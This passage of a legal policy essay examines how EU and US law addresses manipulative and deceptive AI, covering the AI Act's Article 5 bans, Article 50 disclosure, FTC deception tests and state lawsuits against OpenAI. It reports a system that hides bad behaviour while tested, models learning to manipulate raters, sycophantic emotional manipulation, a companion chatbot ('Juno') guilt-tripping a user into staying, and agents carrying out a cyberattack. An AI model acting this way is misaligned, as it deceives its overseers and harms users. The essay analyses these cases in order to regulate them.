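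A bill can also be detailed without imposing a duty, for example by describing at length a study that some agency ought to carry out. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay from April 2026, tries to measure duties directly by scoring 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. A document got 0 if it did not address the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without any operative rule, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if those provisions were backed by something like penalties, audits or an oversight body. The essay then groups the risks into eight areas, which gives 168 combinations of document and area. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Only three or four combinations scored 3, nearly all of them from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

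These are one person's scores for a hand-picked set of documents, so the percentages don't mean much by themselves. They do show how easily voluntary promises can make coverage look better than it is. "Alignment and control", the area closest to goal-driven harm, had the highest average of the eight areas, at 1.04 out of 3. Anthropic's safety policy, which the company can rewrite when it likes, scored 2.3 in that area, while the AI Act scored 1.3. In the same area, monitoring for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing some other aim, scored close to zero across all 21 documents.

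There is some evidence that voluntary principles change little. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical scenarios on subjects such as data collection and honesty to customers. Those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. Hypothetical scenarios are a weak test of how people behave at work, but one might expect a code to have its greatest effect just after someone has read it.

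Legal duties can also have little effect. New York City, for example, barely enforces its audit rule for hiring software. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's election deepfake laws on free speech grounds, though a simple count of enacted laws would still include them.

### Why privacy and discrimination came first

Privacy law had a head start of about fifty years. In the early 1970s governments and large companies were moving their records onto computers, and many people worried about what those files contained. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of conduct. Under the code, no organisation would keep secret files on people. People would be able to find out what their records said and correct them, and an organisation would need their consent before using the data for a new purpose.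 Congress applied similar principles to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, and much of the GDPR develops the same ideas. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions also has a precedent in a French law of 1978, which restricted decisions based solely on a computer's profile of someone.

The American rule against disparate impact began in the same decade, with *Griggs* in 1971. When employers later replaced paper tests with software, lawyers could challenge the software on its results, as they had the tests.

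The first big controversies over AI fitted these older laws well because they concerned software that made or guided decisions about people. One involved COMPAS, a program that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Similar worries about hiring and credit followed. Legislators who wanted to respond could draw on existing terms, case law and, in some places, regulators. Curl and Rozenshtein think privacy may be easier to address than other AI risks because states have spent years building data privacy frameworks that they can adapt.

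Another of Hagendorff's explanations is that the guidelines favour problems for which engineers have, or can develop, technical fixes. This explanation fits privacy better than fairness. Fairness has at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible with one another, so nobody can claim to have fixed it. Still, engineers can measure each of the 21, whereas in 2019 they had no comparable measure of how much a chatbot pressures its user. Hagendorff also blames a typically male preference for an ethics of justice over an ethics of care, since most of the guidelines' known authors were men. This is less convincing, because all three reports in his sample from AI Now, a research institute led by women, also discussed fairness.

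Deception may also have seemed less urgent because Congress had already banned deceptive business practices in 1938. A legislator in 2018 could reasonably have assumed that this ban would cover deceptive chatbots as well as advertisements.

Conversations with AI were a minor concern in early AI policy. Microsoft published guidelines for chatbot developers in 2018, but few people confided in chatbots then. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Most of the proposal dealt with high-risk systems, many of which helped to make decisions about people. It covered manipulation in two short prohibitions, and a separate article required providers to make sure people knew when they were dealing with a machine.

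## What does the EU's ban on manipulative AI cover?

The two prohibitions in the Commission's 2021 proposal became Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine for a company that breaks either rule is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, well above the maximum under the GDPR.

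The proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques. During the negotiations, lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They also extended the ban to systems that distort people's behaviour even if nobody has that objective. An authority would have to prove several things at once to apply the final ban to Juno, though it might seem to fit Juno well.

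### The four conditions

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
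4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the act's highest fines.

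*Subliminal* techniques work outside conscious awareness. The standard example is a picture shown too briefly for the viewer to notice. The Commission's list is broader than the word suggests and includes altering a user's sense of time in a way that causes impatience and dependence.

The act does not define *purposefully manipulative* techniques. The Commission interprets them as techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness. A technique can qualify even if the person knows what is happening, as long as they cannot control or resist its effect, so nagging could count.

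*Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam, and a system that learns to recognise when it is being tested, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The second system deceives its testers rather than its users, but the ban could still apply, because the testers may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and the harm need not fall on the person whose decision the system distorted.

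The Commission borrows its test for the third condition from EU consumer law. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. If a system tailors its approach to each user, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. This matters for chatbots. Juno can draw on six months of Dana's conversations, so a remark that works on her might not affect an average adult.

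The fourth condition covers physical, psychological and financial harm. Lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as "significant", but bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't. An authority decides whether harm was "reasonably likely" by asking whether the company could have foreseen it and whether it took appropriate precautions. A company is not responsible for causes outside its system that it could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's private life that make her depressed. Juno's company would argue that Dana's divorce was such a cause.

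### Companion apps on both sides of the line

The European Commission uses companion apps to illustrate both what the ban covers and what it allows. An app may be illegal if it imitates human speech and emotion in a way that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. An app is legal if its humanlike design merely makes it more appealing and engaging, without manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

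These two apps could run on identical software and differ only in what happens to their users. A company may not know what that will be when it launches its app.

Juno's reply on the night Dana tried to leave looks manipulative, since it made her feel responsible for a computer program's loneliness, and it plausibly changed her behaviour. But an hour of conversation and one month's subscription are not significant harm. To show significant harm, an authority could look for evidence from the whole six months, for example that Dana had stopped seeing friends or sleeping properly, and that Juno was a plausible cause. Or it could show that the app is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to other users, whether or not it harmed Dana. That is probably easier, because the authority can demand the company's data on all its users.

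### People the act treats as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy because the authority does not have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says proof of impairment is unnecessary because children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions. The system must still exploit the vulnerability, materially distort the person's behaviour, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

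The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a game that studies how each child plays and uses unpredictable rewards to make the child play compulsively. Other examples involve money, such as a system that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes who are desperate enough to take them. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. It specifically mentions humanlike systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they spend using them. Under this approach, the case against Juno would be much stronger if Dana were fourteen.

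Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That situation may be extreme poverty, but it can also be temporary, such as unemployment, heavy debt or uncertain migration status. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a), but the authority then has to prove the technique and the impaired decision as well. Excluding loneliness is unfortunate in the case of companion apps, since lonely adults are an obvious market for them. If Dana lost her job, Article 5(1)(b) might protect her, but only against a system that exploited her unemployment.

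A system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not automatically exploit them. However, the Commission would treat it as exploitation if the company knew that the system unlawfully discriminated against them and was likely to cause significant harm, but did nothing to correct it. The company's knowledge matters in this case even though neither ban generally requires intent.

### Advertising and misleading truths

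The act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A company may use AI to match advertisements to people's preferences, but the European Commission calls it manipulation when a system secretly infers a customer's emotions and offers her more expensive products at the moment she is most likely to buy.

The ban's wording does not exempt an AI system for telling the truth, despite a common worry that it does. For example, the travel site that showed an anxious customer reports of lost luggage just before offering him insurance would not be exempt merely because the reports were accurate. A manipulative technique needs no false statement, and a deceptive one can consist of information that is merely misleading. The Commission also points out that under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if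 the way a company presents it distorts the customer's decision.

The travel site would fall outside the ban for a different reason, which is that an unnecessary €40 policy is not significant harm. If the same method persuaded a pensioner to put her savings into a bad investment, the harm would be significant, and the truth of each statement would be no defence.

The Commission describes lawful persuasion as being open about the system's objectives, giving relevant and accurate information, and aligning the interests of both parties. This is a strict standard, and plenty of ordinary advertising would fail it. But a company does not break the law merely by failing it, so in practice whether a system is illegal depends mostly on the harm condition.

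That condition also exempts some techniques that sound alarming. The Commission accepts a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal methods to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. It also accepts fake phishing messages that train employees to recognise real ones.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

The European Commission says that the ban covers AI systems that manipulate people even if no human intends it. According to the Commission, a model may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them when developers train it on human ratings, because manipulating the raters can be a way to score well. The Commission also says that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the system itself, even if nobody programmed it in. Juno's company could argue that Juno did not manipulate Dana "purposefully"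 because the company did not plan the plea, but the Commission's general position contradicts that argument.

Its clearest example is a wellness chatbot meant to promote healthy living. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and did not take appropriate precautions.

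This policy is sensible, but the text may not support it. The words "or the effect" describe the distortion of behaviour, not the technique, so a court could hold that the ban covers unintended consequences only when someone chose a manipulative technique on purpose. "Purposefully" might also apply to "deceptive", although the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which that word does not apply. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would surely argue for the narrower reading, and could quote the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly. However, lawmakers added "effect" during the negotiations, and the Future of Privacy Forum understands that change as extending protection to cases without intent.

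Even on the Commission's reading, some unplanned behaviour is outside the ban. "Merely incidental" manipulation is not covered if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, a system that incidentally makes things up may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users about its limitations and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections. The shop's chatbot that invented a sixty-day return period would almost certainly fall outside the ban.

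So the Commission now judges providers largely by the care they took rather than by purpose. This resembles the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose. It also gives a provider that has documented its precautions well a fairly strong defence, whatever its model outputs.

Juno's case is harder for the company to explain away, because a company that has tuned a model to keep people talking can't easily call it incidental when the model outputs text pleading with someone not to leave.

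### Many small harms

A harm threshold can miss losses that are small for each person but large in total. For example, a shopping assistant could mislead two million people into paying €5 each for a delivery option they don't need, a total of €10 million.

The European Commission lists scale, including the number of people affected, among the factors that make harm significant, which might bring the assistant within the ban. But it also writes that "the individual effects should always be material and significant in each case". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and under the second the assistant's owner would probably not be in breach.

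The Commission tells authorities to consider how harm to one person accumulates, and notes that psychological harm in particular may build up over time without being immediately apparent. Short-lived harm can count if it occurs often. Losing an hour's sleep to a chatbot every night for a year might count, for example, even though losing a single hour is trivial. The threshold can therefore cover gradual harm, contrary to what some critics say, though an authority may well find such harm difficult to prove.

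The threshold is also higher than the GDPR's threshold for automated decisions, where a "similarly significant" effect on a person is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of profiling voters for political targeting, which could significantly affect them without causing significant harm.

Consumer law covers some manipulation that falls below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, so it would be the natural law to use against the shopping assistant, and perhaps against the travel site. But it only protects consumers dealing with businesses. The AI Act covers other settings, such as a chatbot that manipulates someone's political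 opinions, but only if significant harm is at least likely. People are therefore least protected when an AI system manipulates them outside a commercial relationship and significant harm is unlikely.

### The exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company releases a system, or to systems that exist solely for scientific research. The European Commission confirms that, before release, developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Scientists may also study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI. Akbulut and colleagues, who told a model to use manipulative tactics on some of their participants, could have run such an experiment in the EU without violating the ban.

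Research on manipulation would be difficult without this exemption, because nobody can measure a model's ability to manipulate people without letting it try. Researchers must still comply with data protection law, and the Commission expects them to follow recognised ethical standards. The exemption for development does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the ban applies in full once a product is on the market. If Juno's company tested two versions of a farewell message on paying customers to see which kept more of them, Article 5 would still apply, even if the company called the test research.

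### What Article 50 requires people to be told

Article 50 of the AI Act is about disclosure, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four main duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that other software can detect.
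- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions, or sort people by biometric features, must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

People must receive this information clearly, no later than when they first interact with the system or see the content. There are exceptions, including for some police uses. Providers with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission has issued draft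 guidelines on Article 50.

These duties are useful against impersonation. If a caller sounds like a woman's grandson and she learns that the voice is synthetic, the deception collapses. (A criminal will not label the call, of course, but an honest provider's marking may help someone else to detect it.)

They do much less when the user already knows that she is talking to a machine. The shop's customer knew, but knowing it did not help her find out how long she had to return the coat. Dana also knows, because she chose an AI companion, and this may be so obvious that the company does not have to tell her. Juno's claim that it will be lonely still affects her, much as a sad film can make people cry even though they know the actors are pretending.

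The European Commission accepts in a footnote to its guidelines that, despite the notices, deepfakes and chatbots may sometimes still distort people's behaviour enough to undermine their autonomy. Article 5(1)(a) could then apply if its other conditions are met. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats visible disclosure as a measure that reduces the risk of deception, so a company that labels its chatbot somewhat improves its legal position even if the label has no effect on the user.

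Article 50 also doesn't require the company to tell Dana what she would most need to know, which is that it tuned Juno to increase the time she spends using it each day. Yet the Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must understand how an AI system could affect their behaviour. An authority could use that against the company under Article 5(1)(a), but only after establishing significant harm.

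### A ban on one specific product

In 2026 the EU added a very different prohibition to Article 5, on "nudifiers", tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked or sexual image. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and carries the same maximum fine as the bans on manipulation.

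The Commission had not asked for the new ban. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent ban at the same time. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A companion rule covers child sexual abuse material.

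Article 5(1)(a) was badly suited to this problem because it protects people whose decisions an AI system distorts, and a woman whose colleague makes a fake naked picture of her has not made a decision. The new ban does not require a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or proof of significant harm in the particular case. The EU treated the harm as established by describing such material in the preamble as sexual violence and abuse.

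The rule also handles unintended behaviour more clearly than the word "purposefully" does. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An inspector can test whether an outcome is reproducible by giving the system the same request several times. Deployers break the rule only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental generation does not count against them.

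The ban's precise wording leaves out images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and images that reveal no intimate parts, even if they humiliate the person they show. Like most American deepfake laws, it does not protect someone in Dana's position. An equally precise rule for Juno would also be difficult to write, because "I'll miss you" may be harmless in one conversation and manipulative in another.

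### Who enforces the bans

The bans on manipulation and exploitation began to apply on 2 February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2025. The act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to lodge a complaint, has applied only since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether any authority has yet penalised a company under either ban (Article 5(1)(a) and (b)).

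Which regulator is responsible for Juno depends on who built the underlying model. If Juno's company developed it, and it is a general-purpose model, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, handles the case. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the company rents a model from another developer, a national authority is usually responsible.

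The EU's 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can also inspect the company's offices and question its staff. These powers should help the office investigate manipulation, since much of the evidence is in training objectives and user data that outsiders never see. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months. The office can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case without finding that it broke the law. It must publish those decisions and any findings of non-compliance, including the companies' names and any penalties.

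Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so Dana does not need a lawyer. But she would have to realise that Juno's plea might be part of a pattern.

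## Can general law deal with misleading AI output?

Many laws apply to chatbots without mentioning them. Courts and regulators have been deciding for decades when a business has misled its customers, and the technology it used rarely made much difference. If those laws work well enough, legislators may not need special rules on AI deception.

### The case against new law

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about cheaper fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund him because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. The airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered Air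 Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The customer promised sixty days to return a coat by a shop's chatbot could make the same argument. In Europe she could also cite a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against UPC, a Hungarian cable company that gave one subscriber the wrong end date for his contract. The court held that this was a misleading commercial practice even though it was a single, unintentional mistake that affected one person. So her claim would not fail just because it is hard to attribute intent to a model.

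Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, argues that sellers have owed their customers honesty since fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. He thinks online scams are dangerous because deceiving one more person costs almost nothing, not because they are especially deceptive. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can agree that existing law applies to it. EPIC, which campaigns for tougher rules, stresses that "no law has an AI exemption", and Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, endorses the same principle for federal consumer law.

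General law can also be used now. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a consumer protection act from the 1970s, while the EU was postponing much of its AI Act. New rules also have drawbacks. Dickinson objects that the ban on manipulative online interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act may cover truthful offers that are merely very persuasive. He expects the uncertainty to make companies less willing to try new designs.

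This argument is strong for the coat and airline ticket examples, but weaker for chatbots that people use for advice on other things, because of what the legal tests require.

### The American and European tests

The main federal consumer protection agency in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The test for deception comes from a policy statement of 1983, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains. A business deceives consumers if:

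1. it makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead them;
2. they are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do in relation to a product.

The FTC does not have to prove intent. It also does not have to show that the company deceived any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comments to the agency. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

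A practice can be *unfair* even if nothing about it is false or misleading. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so the shopping assistant that cost two million people €5 each would be easier to challenge as unfair than under the AI Act. However, under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, which is a serious obstacle in a case about a companion chatbot.

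The FTC's remedies are also limited. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from using its usual route in court to recover money for consumers, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. State attorneys general can often do more under their own versions of the law; Florida, for example, can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Directive 2005/29, has a similar rule on misleading practices. A trader breaks it by giving false information, or by presenting correct information deceptively, about matters such as a product's main characteristics, its price or the buyer's rights. Leaving out important information can also break the rule. The practice must be likely to deceive the average consumer, whom Dickinson quotes the law as describing as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It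 must also be likely to lead that consumer to a *transactional decision* they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include keeping a product as well as buying one, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance includes continuing to scroll through a feed. National authorities enforce the directive, and since 2022 consumers have had a right to remedies such as compensation. (A separate rule in the same directive covers aggressive practices.)

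### False answers that sell nothing

Legislators wrote these rules with sellers in mind, so it matters a great deal what an AI system was doing when it misled someone. Take three cases:

- A company advertises its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, and it isn't one. The company has made a false claim about its own product, which both systems of law clearly cover.
- A shop's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returning a coat. The false statement came from software, but it concerned a sale, so the rules still apply.
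- A tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot how long she has to contest an eviction. It answers thirty days when the law gives her five, and she loses her home.

The tenant has lost the most but has the weakest claim. Under the American test, her reliance on the answer might be reasonable, but the mistake affected a court deadline, not her choice of a product. Under the European rule, a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A lawyer could argue that answering questions is how the company supplies its chatbot, but missing a court deadline still isn't a transactional decision.

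Other law on false statements has not filled this gap so far. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The court found that the journalist who received the output had not believed it, that ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its accuracy, and that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any loss to himself. The ruling suggests that disclaimers can protect a developer, though a case would be harder to decide if a reader had trusted a false answer and acted on it.

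Lawyers can try to argue the tenant's case as false advertising. If the company promoted its chatbot as a reliable source of legal help, the wrong answer it gave her is evidence that the promotion was false. This strategy is sensible, and regulators use it, but it makes liability depend on the company's marketing. A company that promises little and warns users often could face less legal risk for the same wrong answer.

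The legal case against Juno's maker is stronger than one might expect. Juno's reply that it would be lonely without Dana was a false claim about the product itself, and it may have led her to keep her subscription. A false claim that affects whether a customer keeps paying goes a long way towards meeting the first and third parts of the FTC's test, and keeping a product is a transactional decision in Europe. The second part is harder to meet because Dana knows Juno is software. A court might well hold that a reasonable adult would not believe the claim, so the reply would not count as deception even if it influenced her.

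### What the FTC has done

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about advertising. The FTC said DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said tests showed 53% accuracy on general content. Sayyed lists both cases and those against IntelliVision, over claims about its facial recognition software, and Evolv, which sold security scanners to schools. These cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations at trial.

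The FTC has since retreated from a more ambitious case. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to deceive others, because the service could turn a few words into a detailed customer review with invented facts. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying it unduly burdened innovation.

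The FTC has sought information about companion chatbots but has made few public accusations. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to describe how they test companion products for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

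On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that covers AI output as well as advertising. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* contrasts this with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal, a company could deceive consumers by distorting output towards undisclosed objectives and away from those that users request or reasonably expect. The FTC concentrates on ideological objectives, and the proposal carries out an executive order aimed partly at state AI laws such as Colorado's. But the same theory could also apply to commercial objectives, such as when a company presents a chatbot as a supportive friend while tuning it to maximise daily minutes.

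The FTC's proposed policy statement would not help the tenant. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC distinguishes steering from hallucination, which it attributes to technical and resource limits, and would not treat hallucinations by themselves as a concern under Section 5. A developer's design choices would therefore matter, even though the ordinary test for deception doesn't require intent.

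Courts may also reject the theory. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that it violates the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, by having the FTC decide which outputs are accurate enough. EFF adds that the proposal exceeds the agency's powers and is too vague. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) also treats chatbot output as protected speech, citing the 2011 Supreme Court ruling that protected video games. These objections are strongest where the FTC would have to judge a political answer, and much weaker against a rule that a company must not lie about how it built its product. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

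### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have been less cautious. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Much of Florida's case compares OpenAI's advertisements with ChatGPT's performance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says the advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, without disclosing that it can make mistakes. It then lists alleged failures, such as fabricated court cases and bad tax advice, and cites a medical study in which people who used AI got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who relied on themselves. If that finding is right, it helps Florida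 show that the advertising was false, but it is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT left those people worse off.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through "first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". Florida is trying to treat the chatbot's own wording as a company's statement about its product. If a court accepts this argument, it would clearly apply to Juno's claim to be lonely. The argument is again weakest on whether a reasonable consumer would believe such a claim, though Florida heavily emphasizes children, who may believe it.

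In its unfairness counts, Florida alleges that OpenAI offers a dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks, and with features that promote compulsive use. These counts don't depend on advertising. The state must show an injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits, but it doesn't have to show that anyone believed a false statement.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits, used the same counsel and repeated large passages word for word. The main legal basis is state law on unfair and deceptive practices, and the central allegation, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.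 According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also allege that:

- ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and given dangerous medical advice;
- OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent;
- it collected children's data without proper consent; and
- its autonomous agents committed computer crimes, for which Iowa has a separate count about testing.

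The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, civil penalties and damages. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. It is unusual to ask a state judge for such a restriction under a consumer protection statute.

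OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. That average is reassuring about most teenagers but gives little information about the few who talk to it for hours. OpenAI also called for policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

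Timing may help OpenAI, which introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern earlier events. The states could still seek penalties for past conduct, but they would find it harder to justify orders against a product that has changed. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said some of the teen protections do not work as intended.

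Texas sued OpenAI later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Its case concerns the July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored testing. It also alleges a public nuisance, a claim about endangering the public that does not require a false statement.

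No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits. Florida's is the furthest along. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the case as undecided. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

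The lawsuits may never establish how far the law reaches. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and change Instagram and Facebook to end similar claims by nearly every state. If OpenAI also settles, users may get a safer product, but other companies will still not know whether a chatbot's false answer can itself be a deceptive practice.

### Garcia and Raine

Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, mostly by arguing that the chatbots are defective products. Product liability does not require the output to be false, so it can cover encouragement and bad advice as well as deception.

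Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app drew her son into a sexualised relationship with a chatbot, and that some of its characters presented themselves as real people or licensed therapists.

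In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed every claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress. The surviving claims included one under the Florida consumer act that the state later used against OpenAI. At that stage of a case a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

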